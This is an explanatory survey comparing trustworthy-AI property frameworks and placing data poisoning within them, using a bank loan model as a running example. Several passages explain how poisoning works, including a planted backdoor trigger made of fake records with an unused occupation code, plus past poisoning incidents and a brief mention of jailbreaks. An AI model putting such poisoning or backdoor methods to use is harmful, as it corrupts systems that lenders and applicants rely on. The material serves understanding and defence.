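# Taxonomies of trustworthy AI properties and the place of data poisoning in them

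## What is a taxonomy of trustworthy AI, and what is data poisoning?

A taxonomy of trustworthy AI is an ordered list of the qualities an AI system needs before people have good reason to rely on it. Typical entries are accuracy, safety, security, privacy and fairness. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published several rival lists, known as property frameworks. Security researchers have separately built attack taxonomies, which classify the ways someone can deliberately make an AI system fail.

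In data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to the data a system learns from, or alters the real ones, so that the finished system behaves differently. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of a supplier whose promotional emails stop reaching a customer. A competitor has flooded the customer with spam containing the supplier's name, and the customer's spam filter has learned to treat the name as a sign of spam. The competitor did this without breaking into the filter, which was designed to learn from incoming email.

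### From past applications to a working model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes an AI system as a machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives. Suppose a bank wants such a system to approve or refuse loans. Its training data are the records of 10,000 past applications. Each record contains what the bank knew at the time (income, occupation, amount, purpose) and a label, either "repaid" or "not repaid".

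The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an application into an estimated chance of repayment. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each item x in the application by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ))

Training searches for the parameters that minimize the model's average error over the 10,000 records. Each record adds one term to that average, and the calculation treats true and false records the same way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand therefore warn in joint guidance that, because models learn their decision logic from data, anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

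Before using the model, the bank tests it on records kept out of training. This test usually measures little beyond average performance on ordinary cases. If the results are good enough, the bank deploys the model, which means using it to score new applicants whose outcomes are still unknown. Many organisations skip part of this work by downloading a pre-trained model and fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own data), or by paying an outside firm to do the training.

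The loan model is predictive AI, which takes a case and returns a class or a number. Generative AI produces new content such as text, images or code. Chatbots built on large language models are a familiar example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, treats predictive and generative systems separately and includes data poisoning under both.

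### Property, risk, attack and defence

Writing on trustworthy AI often runs four different things together.

| Term | Meaning | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A quality that people want of the system | The model predicts equally well for applicants from every district |
| Risk | Something that may go wrong, weighed by its likelihood and its harm | The model may refuse sound applicants from one district |
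| Attack | A deliberate act by someone who wants it to go wrong | A rival lender slips invented defaults from that district into the records |
| Defence | A step that makes the attack harder or limits its damage | The bank checks each record against its payment ledger before training |

The pairing of likelihood with harm comes from NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), which includes harm to individuals, communities and society, as well as to the organisation that runs the system.

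The four are easiest to tell apart when data is corrupted by accident. Suppose a clerk importing files from a closed branch enters 100 repaid loans as defaults. The resulting dataset could be identical to one that a rival had falsified. The error would damage the same property, and the same ledger check would catch it, but there was no attack. Vassilev and colleagues therefore leave accidental flaws out of their catalogue. A property framework has to include them, because a wrongly refused applicant is harmed just as much when the error was accidental.

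The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mixes deliberate attacks with ordinary data-quality problems. Under the heading of maliciously modified data, the agencies list five "risks": adversarial threats, poor or missing metadata, statistical bias, poisoning through inaccurate information, and duplicate records. Bias, duplicates and gaps in metadata are usually not malicious. Grouping them with attacks does little harm in a security team's checklist, but it doesn't help readers understand what kind of thing poisoning is.

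The agencies try to distinguish poisoning from data drift, in which a model gets worse because the world has changed since its training data was collected. They advise that a slow decline suggests drift and an abrupt change suggests an attacker. That rule would catch a clumsy attacker, but it could miss someone who fed the bank two false records a week for a year, which would probably cause no abrupt change.

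### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something people give, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that each can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know. Prejudice leads to the opposite error, in which people withhold trust from someone who deserves it. An AI system can pass on such an error if it wrongly classes a loan applicant as ineligible and people then doubt the applicant's ability to repay.

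*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a model as trustworthy with respect to a contract, meaning a particular thing the model must be able to do. Trust is warranted only if it is caused by that ability, so that a change in the model's trustworthiness could change the trust. If loan officers would stay confident in their model however much its training data was poisoned, their trust is unwarranted, even while the model is sound. Contracts also explain why the lists of trustworthy AI properties have several entries. A model can satisfy one contract, such as predicting repayment well on average, and violate another, such as treating districts alike.

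Many philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. People rely on a lamp or a car, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by one or to demand an apology from it. On this view, trust requires something beyond reliance, such as goodwill or commitment in the one who is trusted. Durán and Pozzi set out this position and the replies to it without settling the question. Property frameworks mostly don't need an answer, because they describe the system, not the user's attitude. A working group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of two international standards bodies, proposed to define trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Poisoning makes verification difficult because a poisoned model may meet every expectation that the bank thinks to check and still fail others.

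### Security goals and the main attacks

Well before machine learning became widespread, computer security sought three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), written for US government systems, defines each property and its loss. Confidentiality is lost when someone discloses information without authorization, integrity when someone modifies or destroys it without authorization, and availability when users cannot access or use it.

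These terms change meaning slightly when researchers apply them to trained models. For Vassilev and colleagues, an integrity violation forces a system to produce outputs that suit the attacker. Their availability attacks include poisoning that degrades a model until it is useless, even if the computers running it work perfectly. They mostly write "privacy" where older security writing has "confidentiality". Under the 2004 definition, an intruder who adds false records to the bank's database breaches integrity as soon as the records enter it, while under the machine-learning definition the breach occurs only when the model's decisions change to suit the attacker.

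An evasion attack alters an input to the finished model without changing its training. For example, an applicant might restate the loan's purpose, or move income from one field to another, until the application passes. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) treats deliberate manipulation of inputs as a growing and neglected problem for lenders.

Data poisoning happens at the training stage, and the attacker needs to control only part of the training data. Model poisoning changes the model's parameters, or a pre-trained component that a supplier delivers. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Data poisoning is one way to produce this effect, and changing the model directly is another. Cinà and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which a yellow sticker made a poisoned traffic-sign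 classifier read stop signs as speed limits. Privacy attacks extract information. In membership inference, for instance, the attacker works out whether a given person's record was among the bank's 10,000.

Data poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, although Vassilev and colleagues consider it hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The cases they document all involve systems that kept learning from data the public submitted. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that shares and classifies malware, until it misclassified that family. A lender that regularly retrains its model on its latest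 applications is similarly exposed.

### One hundred false records

Now suppose an attacker adds 100 false records to the bank's 10,000, through an insider, a purchased dataset or invented borrowers. The training set then holds 10,100 records, just under 1% of them false. The damage depends heavily on which 100 records the attacker chose.

To make the model worse for everyone, the attacker picks records that contradict the rest, such as secure, well-paid applicants who defaulted and unpromising ones who repaid. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes how reversed default labels could lead a model to approve high-risk loans or deny legitimate borrowers. One per cent may be too little for this. Vassilev and colleagues note that plain label flipping can require a large share of the data to degrade the whole model. A more skilful attacker would compute the most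 damaging records. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) did this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, and tested their attacks on data from loan assessment, health care and real estate.

The attacker might instead want the bank to refuse one person, a baker who competes with the attacker's shop. All 100 records would then resemble the baker's application, with the same trade and a similar income and loan amount, and all would end in default. The bank's test would show little effect, because few of the records it held back resemble the baker's. A flexible model can learn an exception for a very narrow profile, but logistic regression, which has one weight per item, would also lower the scores of other people who share the baker's trade or income.

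False defaults spread across one district harm a whole group. If 400 of the genuine records come from that district and the attacker adds 100 false defaults, one in five of the district's training records is false, although the attacker has supplied only 1% of the total. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the number of false records needed to attack a subpopulation is proportional to its size, so it takes few to harm a small group. Cinà and colleagues add that attacks on fairness can preserve a model's accuracy, which lets the model pass the usual validation.

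*POTs* (2018), a paper on technologies that protect people from the effects of automated systems, describes a similar experiment that ran in the opposite direction. It simulated a bank with a logistic regression model trained on 800 German loan applications. Adding ten applications, or 1.25% of the training set, cut the number of false negatives (applicants refused a loan they would have repaid) in a target group by nine. When randomly drawn applications arrived as well, the reduction was seven. This is poisoning from the bank's point of view but looks like a remedy to the applicants. However, *POTs* also raises the possibility that easier credit is predatory and leaves borrowers poorer in the long run.

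The attacker's remaining option is to plant a trigger. Each of the 100 records describes an applicant with no income, contains an occupation code that no genuine applicant has ever used, and is labeled "repaid". To fit these records, training gives the code a large positive weight. Decisions about genuine applicants hardly change, and the bank's test results look normal. Months later, an accomplice with no income enters the code, and the model approves the loan.

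In every version of the example, somebody added 100 rows to a table, but the trustworthy property that was lost differs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists data poisoning among common security concerns, but it discusses robustness under validity and reliability, the provenance of training data under accountability and transparency, and bias in datasets under fairness. Poisoning could be classified under security because someone attacked the system, under robustness because the model failed to withstand the added rows, under data quality because a clerk could add the same rows by mistake, under fairness because one district was harmed, or under all of them.

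## Which properties do the main frameworks list, and where do they differ?

The published lists of trustworthy AI properties divide the same ground differently, and some of them leave parts of it out.

### Seven published lists

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The group began with four ethical principles, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, give as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements:

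- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Each requirement has sub-items. Technical robustness and safety, for instance, covers resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five of them describe trustworthy AI: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The revision moved privacy into the heading of the second principle and added a passage on misinformation that AI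 amplifies.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three are single qualities: safe, privacy-enhanced, and fair, which includes managing harmful bias. The other four are pairs: valid and reliable, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, and accountable and transparent. It places accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable".

NIST took several of its definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), an international vocabulary of trustworthiness for products and services in general. It lists 15 examples of characteristics alphabetically, without any hierarchy, from accountability and accuracy to transparency and usability. Fairness and explainability are not among them, probably because the vocabulary has to suit products of every kind, including those, such as water pumps, to which fairness doesn't apply. ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020),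 which is specifically about AI, gives a similar but shorter set of examples with its definition of trustworthiness, and discusses bias, explainability and human control in the body of the document.

In the academic literature, Liu and colleagues organise their survey of technical methods around six dimensions: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, auditability and accountability, and environmental well-being. The survey also contains a longer list of 13 principles, grouped by technical, user and social perspectives. The longer list includes accuracy, usability and availability, which are not among the six dimensions.

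Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built *TrustLLM*, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for large language models, and ran it on 16 models. They named eight dimensions of trustworthiness but tested six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. They left out the other two, transparency and accountability, because these are hard to benchmark.

In the table below, "heading" means that a property's name, or a close equivalent, appears in one of a list's main entries, and "sub-item" means that it appears only in the text beneath an entry. TS 5723 has no levels, so everything in its list counts as a heading. For TR 24028, the examples attached to the definition count as headings, and topics from the body of the document count as sub-items. The table omits a few general product qualities from the two ISO documents, such as authenticity and usability.

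| Property | EU group | OECD | NIST | TS 5723 | TR 24028 | Liu and colleagues | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sub-item | Absent | Sub-item | Heading | Sub-item | Sub-item | Heading (as truthfulness) |
| Reliability | Sub-item | Absent | Heading | Heading | Heading | Absent | Absent |
| Robustness | Heading | Heading | Sub-item | Heading | Sub-item | Heading | Heading |
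| Safety | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Security | Sub-item | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Sub-item | Sub-item |
| Privacy | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Fairness | Heading | Heading | Heading | Absent | Sub-item | Heading | Heading |
| Explainability | Sub-item | Heading | Heading | Absent | Sub-item | Heading | Absent |
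| Transparency | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Sub-item | Absent (named, not tested) |
| Accountability | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Absent (named, not tested) |
| Human oversight | Heading | Sub-item | Sub-item | Heading (as controllability) | Sub-item | Absent (deferred) | Absent |
| Environmental well-being | Heading | Sub-item | Absent | Absent | Absent | Heading | Absent |
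| Machine ethics | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Heading |

Only safety and privacy are headings in every column, and the agreement on safety is thinner than it looks.

### One word, two meanings

The frameworks differ most on robustness. NIST treats the word as a synonym for generalizability and quotes the TS 5723 definition, which requires maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", so it places robustness under "valid and reliable". A loan model is robust in this sense if it still predicts well during a recession, or in a town where the bank has never lent before. The EU group puts robustness in the same requirement as safety, and the first sub-item there is resilience to attack. In this sense, the model must also withstand a broker who words applications to get them past it.

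Researchers distinguish natural robustness (keeping performance under ordinary change) from adversarial robustness (keeping it when an attacker chooses the change). NIST covers attackers mostly under "secure and resilient", where it extends resilience to adversarial use of the model or the data. Liu and colleagues use robustness for both, since they count random noise and deliberately designed changes as perturbations of the input. TrustLLM tests robustness with noisy inputs and unfamiliar tasks, and puts jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, under safety. A supplier who tells the bank that a model "has been shown to be robust" may therefore have tested it on last year's applicants from another region but not against deliberate attacks.

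Definitions of safety vary almost as much. NIST, again borrowing from TS 5723, calls a system safe if it does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Liu and colleagues are concerned mainly with models that can be fooled by small changes to an input, such as a car's vision system that misreads an altered road sign. For TrustLLM, a safe model refuses harmful requests and avoids toxic language, and it also loses marks for refusing harmless requests. A chatbot could do well on all of those tests and still be unsafe in NIST's sense if a hospital let it set drug doses.

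### Different groupings

Lists that contain the same properties may group them differently. The EU group makes explainability a part of transparency, while Liu and colleagues mention transparency in their discussion of explainability. The OECD puts the two under one heading. NIST separates them, pairing transparency with accountability and explainability with interpretability.

NIST justifies separating transparency, explainability and interpretability by matching each to a different question. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did and what the decision means to the user. Suppose a bank uses a logistic regression model to refuse a loan applicant. Transparency would let her find out that a model handled her application, which version it was and what data the bank had trained it on. Explainability would let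 her see the model's weights and how they were summed. Interpretability would let her understand why she was refused, which might be that she asked for a large loan relative to her income. The distinction is useful, but how and why are hard to separate in a model this simple, because the weights supply most of both answers.

The frameworks also differ in where they put privacy. It is a separate property in NIST's list and in Liu and colleagues' six. The OECD treats it as one of several human rights and democratic values, next to fairness. The EU group combines it with data governance, which includes the quality and integrity of data, and no other list mentions data in a heading. A company that assigns one requirement to each department may therefore make its privacy staff responsible for errors in the training data, which they may have little experience of looking for.

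Grouping also makes scores hard to compare. Meeting six of the EU group's seven requirements is not equivalent to having six of NIST's seven characteristics. Robustness, for example, makes up half of one EU requirement but only a few paragraphs of one NIST characteristic.

### Entries that only some lists have

Human oversight is the first of the EU group's requirements but isn't one of Liu and colleagues' six dimensions. The EU guidelines describe three forms. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in each decision, as when a loan officer signs off every refusal. With a human on the loop, people take part in the design and monitor the system as it runs. With a human in command, someone oversees the whole activity and can decide not to use the system in a given situation, or at all.

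Liu and colleagues left oversight out of their six dimensions because little research on computational methods for it had been published by 2021. They call it as important as the dimensions they chose and defer it to a chapter on future work. Their longer list includes the principle that people can always withdraw decision-making power from an AI system. In NIST's list, oversight appears in scattered remarks, for example that the ability to shut a system down, modify it or have a person step in can make it safer.

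Only the EU group and Liu et al. give environmental well-being a full heading. Liu et al. cite an estimate that training BERT, an early language model, emitted around 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide, comparable to a return flight across America. NIST's chapter on trustworthiness mentions the environment as something an unsafe system might endanger, but does not mention the energy a system consumes.

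Whether energy use belongs on the list can depend on how a framework defines trustworthiness. A model can waste a great deal of electricity and still be accurate, secure and fair. If trustworthiness means that people can rely on a system's output, energy use doesn't count, though it still affects whether the system is worth having. The ISO documents define trustworthiness by what stakeholders expect, so low energy use counts if stakeholders expect it. Liu and colleagues use an exceptionally demanding definition, under which trustworthy AI brings benefits with no threat or risk of harm. That makes almost any harm to society relevant, but probably no real system would qualify.

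Truthfulness and machine ethics appear as headings only in TrustLLM, because it tests language models. The bank's model returns only a probability, which can be scored for accuracy, while a language model produces statements, which can be untruthful in ways that a simple accuracy score would miss. Huang, Sun and colleagues count several such failures, including sycophancy, in which the output agrees with a user's mistake. Their machine ethics tests examine, among other things, a model's assessments of actions that people describe to it, so they don't apply to the bank's model.

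### Models and organisations

Two banks could run the same model but differ in accountability. If only the first keeps records of every version, tells applicants when a model has assessed them and has staff who can reverse a wrong refusal, then only the first is accountable. The model is equally accurate and robust at both banks, because these properties depend on its parameters and the test data.

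The lists mix these two sorts of property and don't always mark the difference. NIST comes closest to doing so. It treats all seven characteristics as attributes of a system in its social setting, and adds that accountability and transparency also relate to processes and activities around the system. The OECD addresses its principles to "AI actors", defined in NIST's quotation as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. The EU group's sub-items include redress for people harmed and stakeholder participation, neither of which anyone could find by inspecting a model.

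Liu and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately define trustworthy AI mainly in terms of the technology itself. They say that the related concepts of beneficial AI and responsible AI include requirements for users and for those who govern AI. One of the responsible-AI lists they describe, from a Chinese national committee, has eight principles, at least two of which (shared responsibility and agile governance) describe institutions. Yet Liu and colleagues keep accountability as a dimension, even though it consists of things people do. They explain it as assessment by a third party and, where necessary, the assignment of responsibility for a failure.

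Several properties depend on both the model and the organisation using it. A model can breach privacy by leaking personal data in its outputs, and a bank can do so by keeping old applications in an unlocked folder. Fairness also depends on more than a model's predictions. NIST notes that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. An automated benchmark can measure the model's part in such a property but very little of the organisation's, which limits what a buyer can learn from a high score on TrustLLM or any similar test.

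### NIST's diagram

NIST is unusual in publishing a diagram of how its seven characteristics relate. "Valid and reliable" is a wide block at the bottom. Five boxes stand on it: safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others.

Validity is at the bottom because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Under the ISO definition that NIST uses, validating a system means confirming with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A loan model that approved applications at random could be secure, reveal no personal information and treat every district alike, but the bank would still have no reason to rely on it. Because validation is specific to a use, a model validated for small personal loans has not been validated for mortgages.

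The vertical box means that accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has these properties. If the bank cannot find out what data a supplier used, it will struggle to check a claim that the model is fair, both at first and after each update.

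NIST's figure only loosely matches the surrounding text. The text says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which, taken literally, makes every characteristic as necessary as the one at the bottom of the figure. NIST also says that all characteristics rarely apply in every setting. One way to reconcile these remarks, though NIST doesn't state it, is that validity always applies, while each of the others applies only in some settings but is just as necessary there.

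The text also connects the five upper boxes, although the diagram makes them look independent of each other. Privacy risks may influence security, bias and transparency. Resilience, in an upper box, is closely related to robustness, which is in the bottom block. NIST acknowledges trade-offs among the characteristics but does not rank them, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. The diagram is best read as a memory aid that includes two claims, one about validity and one about transparency.

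### The revision of the NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 and is now rewriting it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 prompted the rewrite. The text archived by AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that NIST revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Read literally, the instruction would hardly affect the seven characteristics. NIST's chapter on trustworthiness mentions neither misinformation nor climate change, and it comes closest to the remaining subject when it says that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity". The executive summary might need more editing because it discusses inequitable outcomes and sustainability. A broader reading could affect the fairness characteristic, which deals with harmful bias and discrimination. NIST has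 published nothing that shows which reading it will adopt.

The same passage of the plan says that the government should buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Bias here means political slant, whereas NIST's framework uses the word more broadly, covering systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive bias, any of which can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent. If the revised framework adopts the plan's usage, one of the seven headings could change meaning even if its wording stays the same. Elsewhere, AGORA's text of the plan supports other work on trustworthiness, calling for a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness led by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

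As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have released a draft of the revised AI RMF. In slides for its advisory committee in March, NIST (2026) listed "Revised NIST AI RMF" among work still to come. The project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces the revision but offers version 1.0 for download.

Any new version may have a different name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that an executive order of September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", a word that usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". A draft update of NIST's attack catalogue, announced in November (NIST, 2026), already refers to "SI systems".

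NIST continues to build on its 2023 list. In April 2026 it published a short concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), for a profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting, as NIST's 2024 profile did for generative AI. According to the note, the new profile will address the trustworthiness characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF", so it will cover all seven. NIST's web page *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and comment.

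Sheh and Stanley's emphasis is nevertheless different. They write about deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually under strain instead of collapsing). Their examples include plant-monitoring systems hardened against adversarial input, diagnostic assistants with an AI bill of materials (an inventory of a system's components) so that others can trace and audit their recommendations, and compliance monitoring with a human in the loop. They also stress a "heightened need for adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages". The 2023 framework defines robustness as generalizability, but here NIST staff use the word in a sense closer to the EU group's.

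Sheh and Stanley never mention fairness or privacy by name. This doesn't show that NIST has dropped them, given the reference to the full set of characteristics, and a system that monitors a turbine for faults raises few questions about either. Other infrastructure systems do. For example, a utility that used AI to choose which neighbourhoods lose power first in a shortage would need to show that the choice was fair. If the model relied on household meter readings, the utility would also have to protect those.

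## How are these taxonomies built, and what makes one good?

The lists differ partly because people built them in different ways. Some adapted an older engineering vocabulary, some convened committees, and others counted which properties recurred in earlier documents. The method influences which properties reach a list and whether anyone can explain why others were left out.

### The vocabulary of dependable computing

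Engineers were defining the qualities of a reliable computer decades before governments published principles for AI. Two professional groups set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980. After several rounds of revision, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) published a much-expanded version in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They separate attributes, threats and means. The attributes are the qualities people want from a system. They include the classic security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, together with three more:

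- reliability: the system continues to deliver correct service
- safety: it has no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment
- maintainability: people can modify and repair it

Avižienis and colleagues treat security as the combination of the three security goals, not as a seventh attribute. An earlier version of the taxonomy, published in a 1992 book, treated it as a separate attribute.

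The threats form a causal chain. A fault causes an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, or departure from correct service. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant. In the bank's loan model, the backdoor is a large weight on the unused occupation code, and it is a dormant fault until an accomplice enters the code. The inflated score is then the error, and the approved loan is the failure. The means are the ways engineers deal with faults, which are to prevent, tolerate and remove them, and to forecast how many remain and what they might do. Data poisoning would go under threats, so nobody would have to decide which attribute it belongs to.

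The scheme's definition of correct service, as service that implements the system's function, fits machine learning less well. For conventional software, a written specification describes that function. The bank has no written rule for recognizing who will repay and relies largely on the labels in its training records instead, so someone who falsifies labels corrupts both the model and the standard for judging it. If the bank's test records come from the same source, they may contain the same false labels. Avižienis and colleagues allow for failures caused by an inadequate specification, but they were probably not considering a specification that an attacker could edit one record at a time.

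Their attributes also include nothing about fairness or explainability. The builders of AI lists had to find those elsewhere.

### Committees and public drafts

The EU's expert group derived its seven requirements from four ethical principles. NIST relied more on consultation. In 2020 Congress directed it to produce a framework, and NIST then issued a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops. Each workshop drew hundreds of participants from around the world, according to *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Newman, 2023). During this process, NIST (2021) also circulated a draft taxonomy that set the OECD and EU lists side by side, hoping to encourage consensus.

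Consultation lets the people who will have to use a list object to it, which is an advantage for a voluntary framework. But it does much less to keep the list free of overlap. Someone who wants resilience included has little reason to mind that it overlaps with security, and giving two groups a joint heading is easier than telling one of them that its property is redundant. This may be why four of NIST's seven headings are pairs joined by "and", although NIST doesn't explain the pairing that way. A government can also change a consensus list without seeking a new consensus. In 2025, for example, the White House instructed NIST to remove certain subjects from its framework.

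### Coding existing documents

Researchers can also start from existing lists. They collect documents, label passages with short codes, and group related codes under broader principles. In the best-known example, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched link collections and Google for ethics guidelines until April 2019 and collected 84 documents. Two reviewers developed the codes independently to reduce subjective bias, and the analysis produced 11 principles.

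| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the codes it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Non-discrimination, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Security, safety, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, common good |
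| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the first five each appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues call this an emerging convergence.

The counts depend heavily on how the researchers merged the codes. Security and safety both fall under non-maleficence, so a guideline that mentions only bodily injury and one that mentions only hackers each count once toward the 60. Readers therefore can't tell from the table how many guidelines cover protection against attackers. Accuracy, reliability and robustness are not among the codes, whereas NIST makes "valid and reliable" the base of its diagram. Trust is only one of the eleven principles, and two-thirds of the documents lack it,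 but NIST and the EU group use trustworthiness as the name for their whole lists.

A count also reflects the sample's biases. Twenty of the documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had one of its own. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have favoured English. Later researchers used larger samples. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* covers 112 documents from 25 countries and emphasizes differences between governments, companies and non-governmental organisations where other studies had found some agreement. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviews 200 documents and examines who issued them as well as what they contain. A larger sample reduces the influence of any one search but doesn't solve the problem of merged codes.

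Frequency also doesn't establish that a property deserves its place in a taxonomy. Sustainability appears in only 14 documents, and Jobin and colleagues consider that a problem with the documents because AI consumes so much energy, a reason that doesn't come from the count.

### The life cycle and the technical literature

Jessica Newman, of the University of California, Berkeley, divided NIST's seven characteristics into 150 properties. She linked each property to the parts of the AI life cycle where it is likely to matter most and to the relevant passages of NIST's guidance on managing risk. Knowledgespeak's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* reports that she drew on papers, policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop in July 2022.

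NIST's framework lists the characteristics and describes what organisations should do, but it doesn't explain in any detail how the two relate. Newman wanted to fill that gap. With her taxonomy, a researcher working on accessibility can look up that property and find the relevant tasks. Working in this much detail also led her to include properties that NIST mentions only indirectly, such as people's ability to opt out of an AI system. The drawback is that 150 properties are too many for a team to remember, unlike NIST's seven, so people will have to look them up.

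Other taxonomies come from surveys of technical papers. Liu and colleagues organised their six dimensions around computational methods and left out human oversight because few such methods existed for it. A list like this helps an engineer find tools but is a poor guide to what a bank owes its applicants, because a duty can be important long before anyone writes an algorithm for it.

Many researchers don't explain how they built their taxonomies. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) examined 73 computing and business papers that proposed new taxonomies. Thirty did not identify a method. The reviewers classed 24 of the 73, including half of the 20 computer science papers, as intuitive, meaning that the researchers had apparently relied on their own sense of what belonged together. The survey stops at 2009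 and isn't about AI, so it gives no figure for trustworthiness lists, but it suggests that unexplained categories are common in the field.

### Lists, trees, layers and grids

The simplest kind of taxonomy is a flat list, such as the OECD's five principles or the alphabetical entries in ISO/IEC TS 5723. A flat list doesn't specify how its entries relate, so it is easy to extend and can't be wrong about those relationships.

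A tree adds levels. The EU group's tree runs from principles to requirements to sub-items, and Avižienis and colleagues draw one that branches into attributes, threats and means. Trees make items easy to find if each item has only one natural parent. Explainability has no single natural parent, and the EU group and NIST put it in different places.

Layers express dependence, as when NIST's diagram puts validity beneath the other characteristics. They suit claims about what has to come first.

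In a grid, every item takes a value on each of several dimensions. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arose during development or use, whether people or nature caused it, and whether the cause was malicious. Each viewpoint has two options, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Only 31 are likely, partly because some viewpoints don't apply to some faults (a lightning strike has no intent). The false district records that a rival planted and the ones that a clerk entered by mistake would share most of their values but differ on malice. A tree would have to separate them at some level. NIST's attack catalogue also mainly uses dimensions. Its November 2026 draft organises attacks by machine-learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

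### Tests of a good classification

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ, where each dimension Dᵢ is a set of at least two characteristics Cᵢ₁, Cᵢ₂ and so on. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics within a dimension must be mutually exclusive (no object has two) and collectively exhaustive (no object has none).

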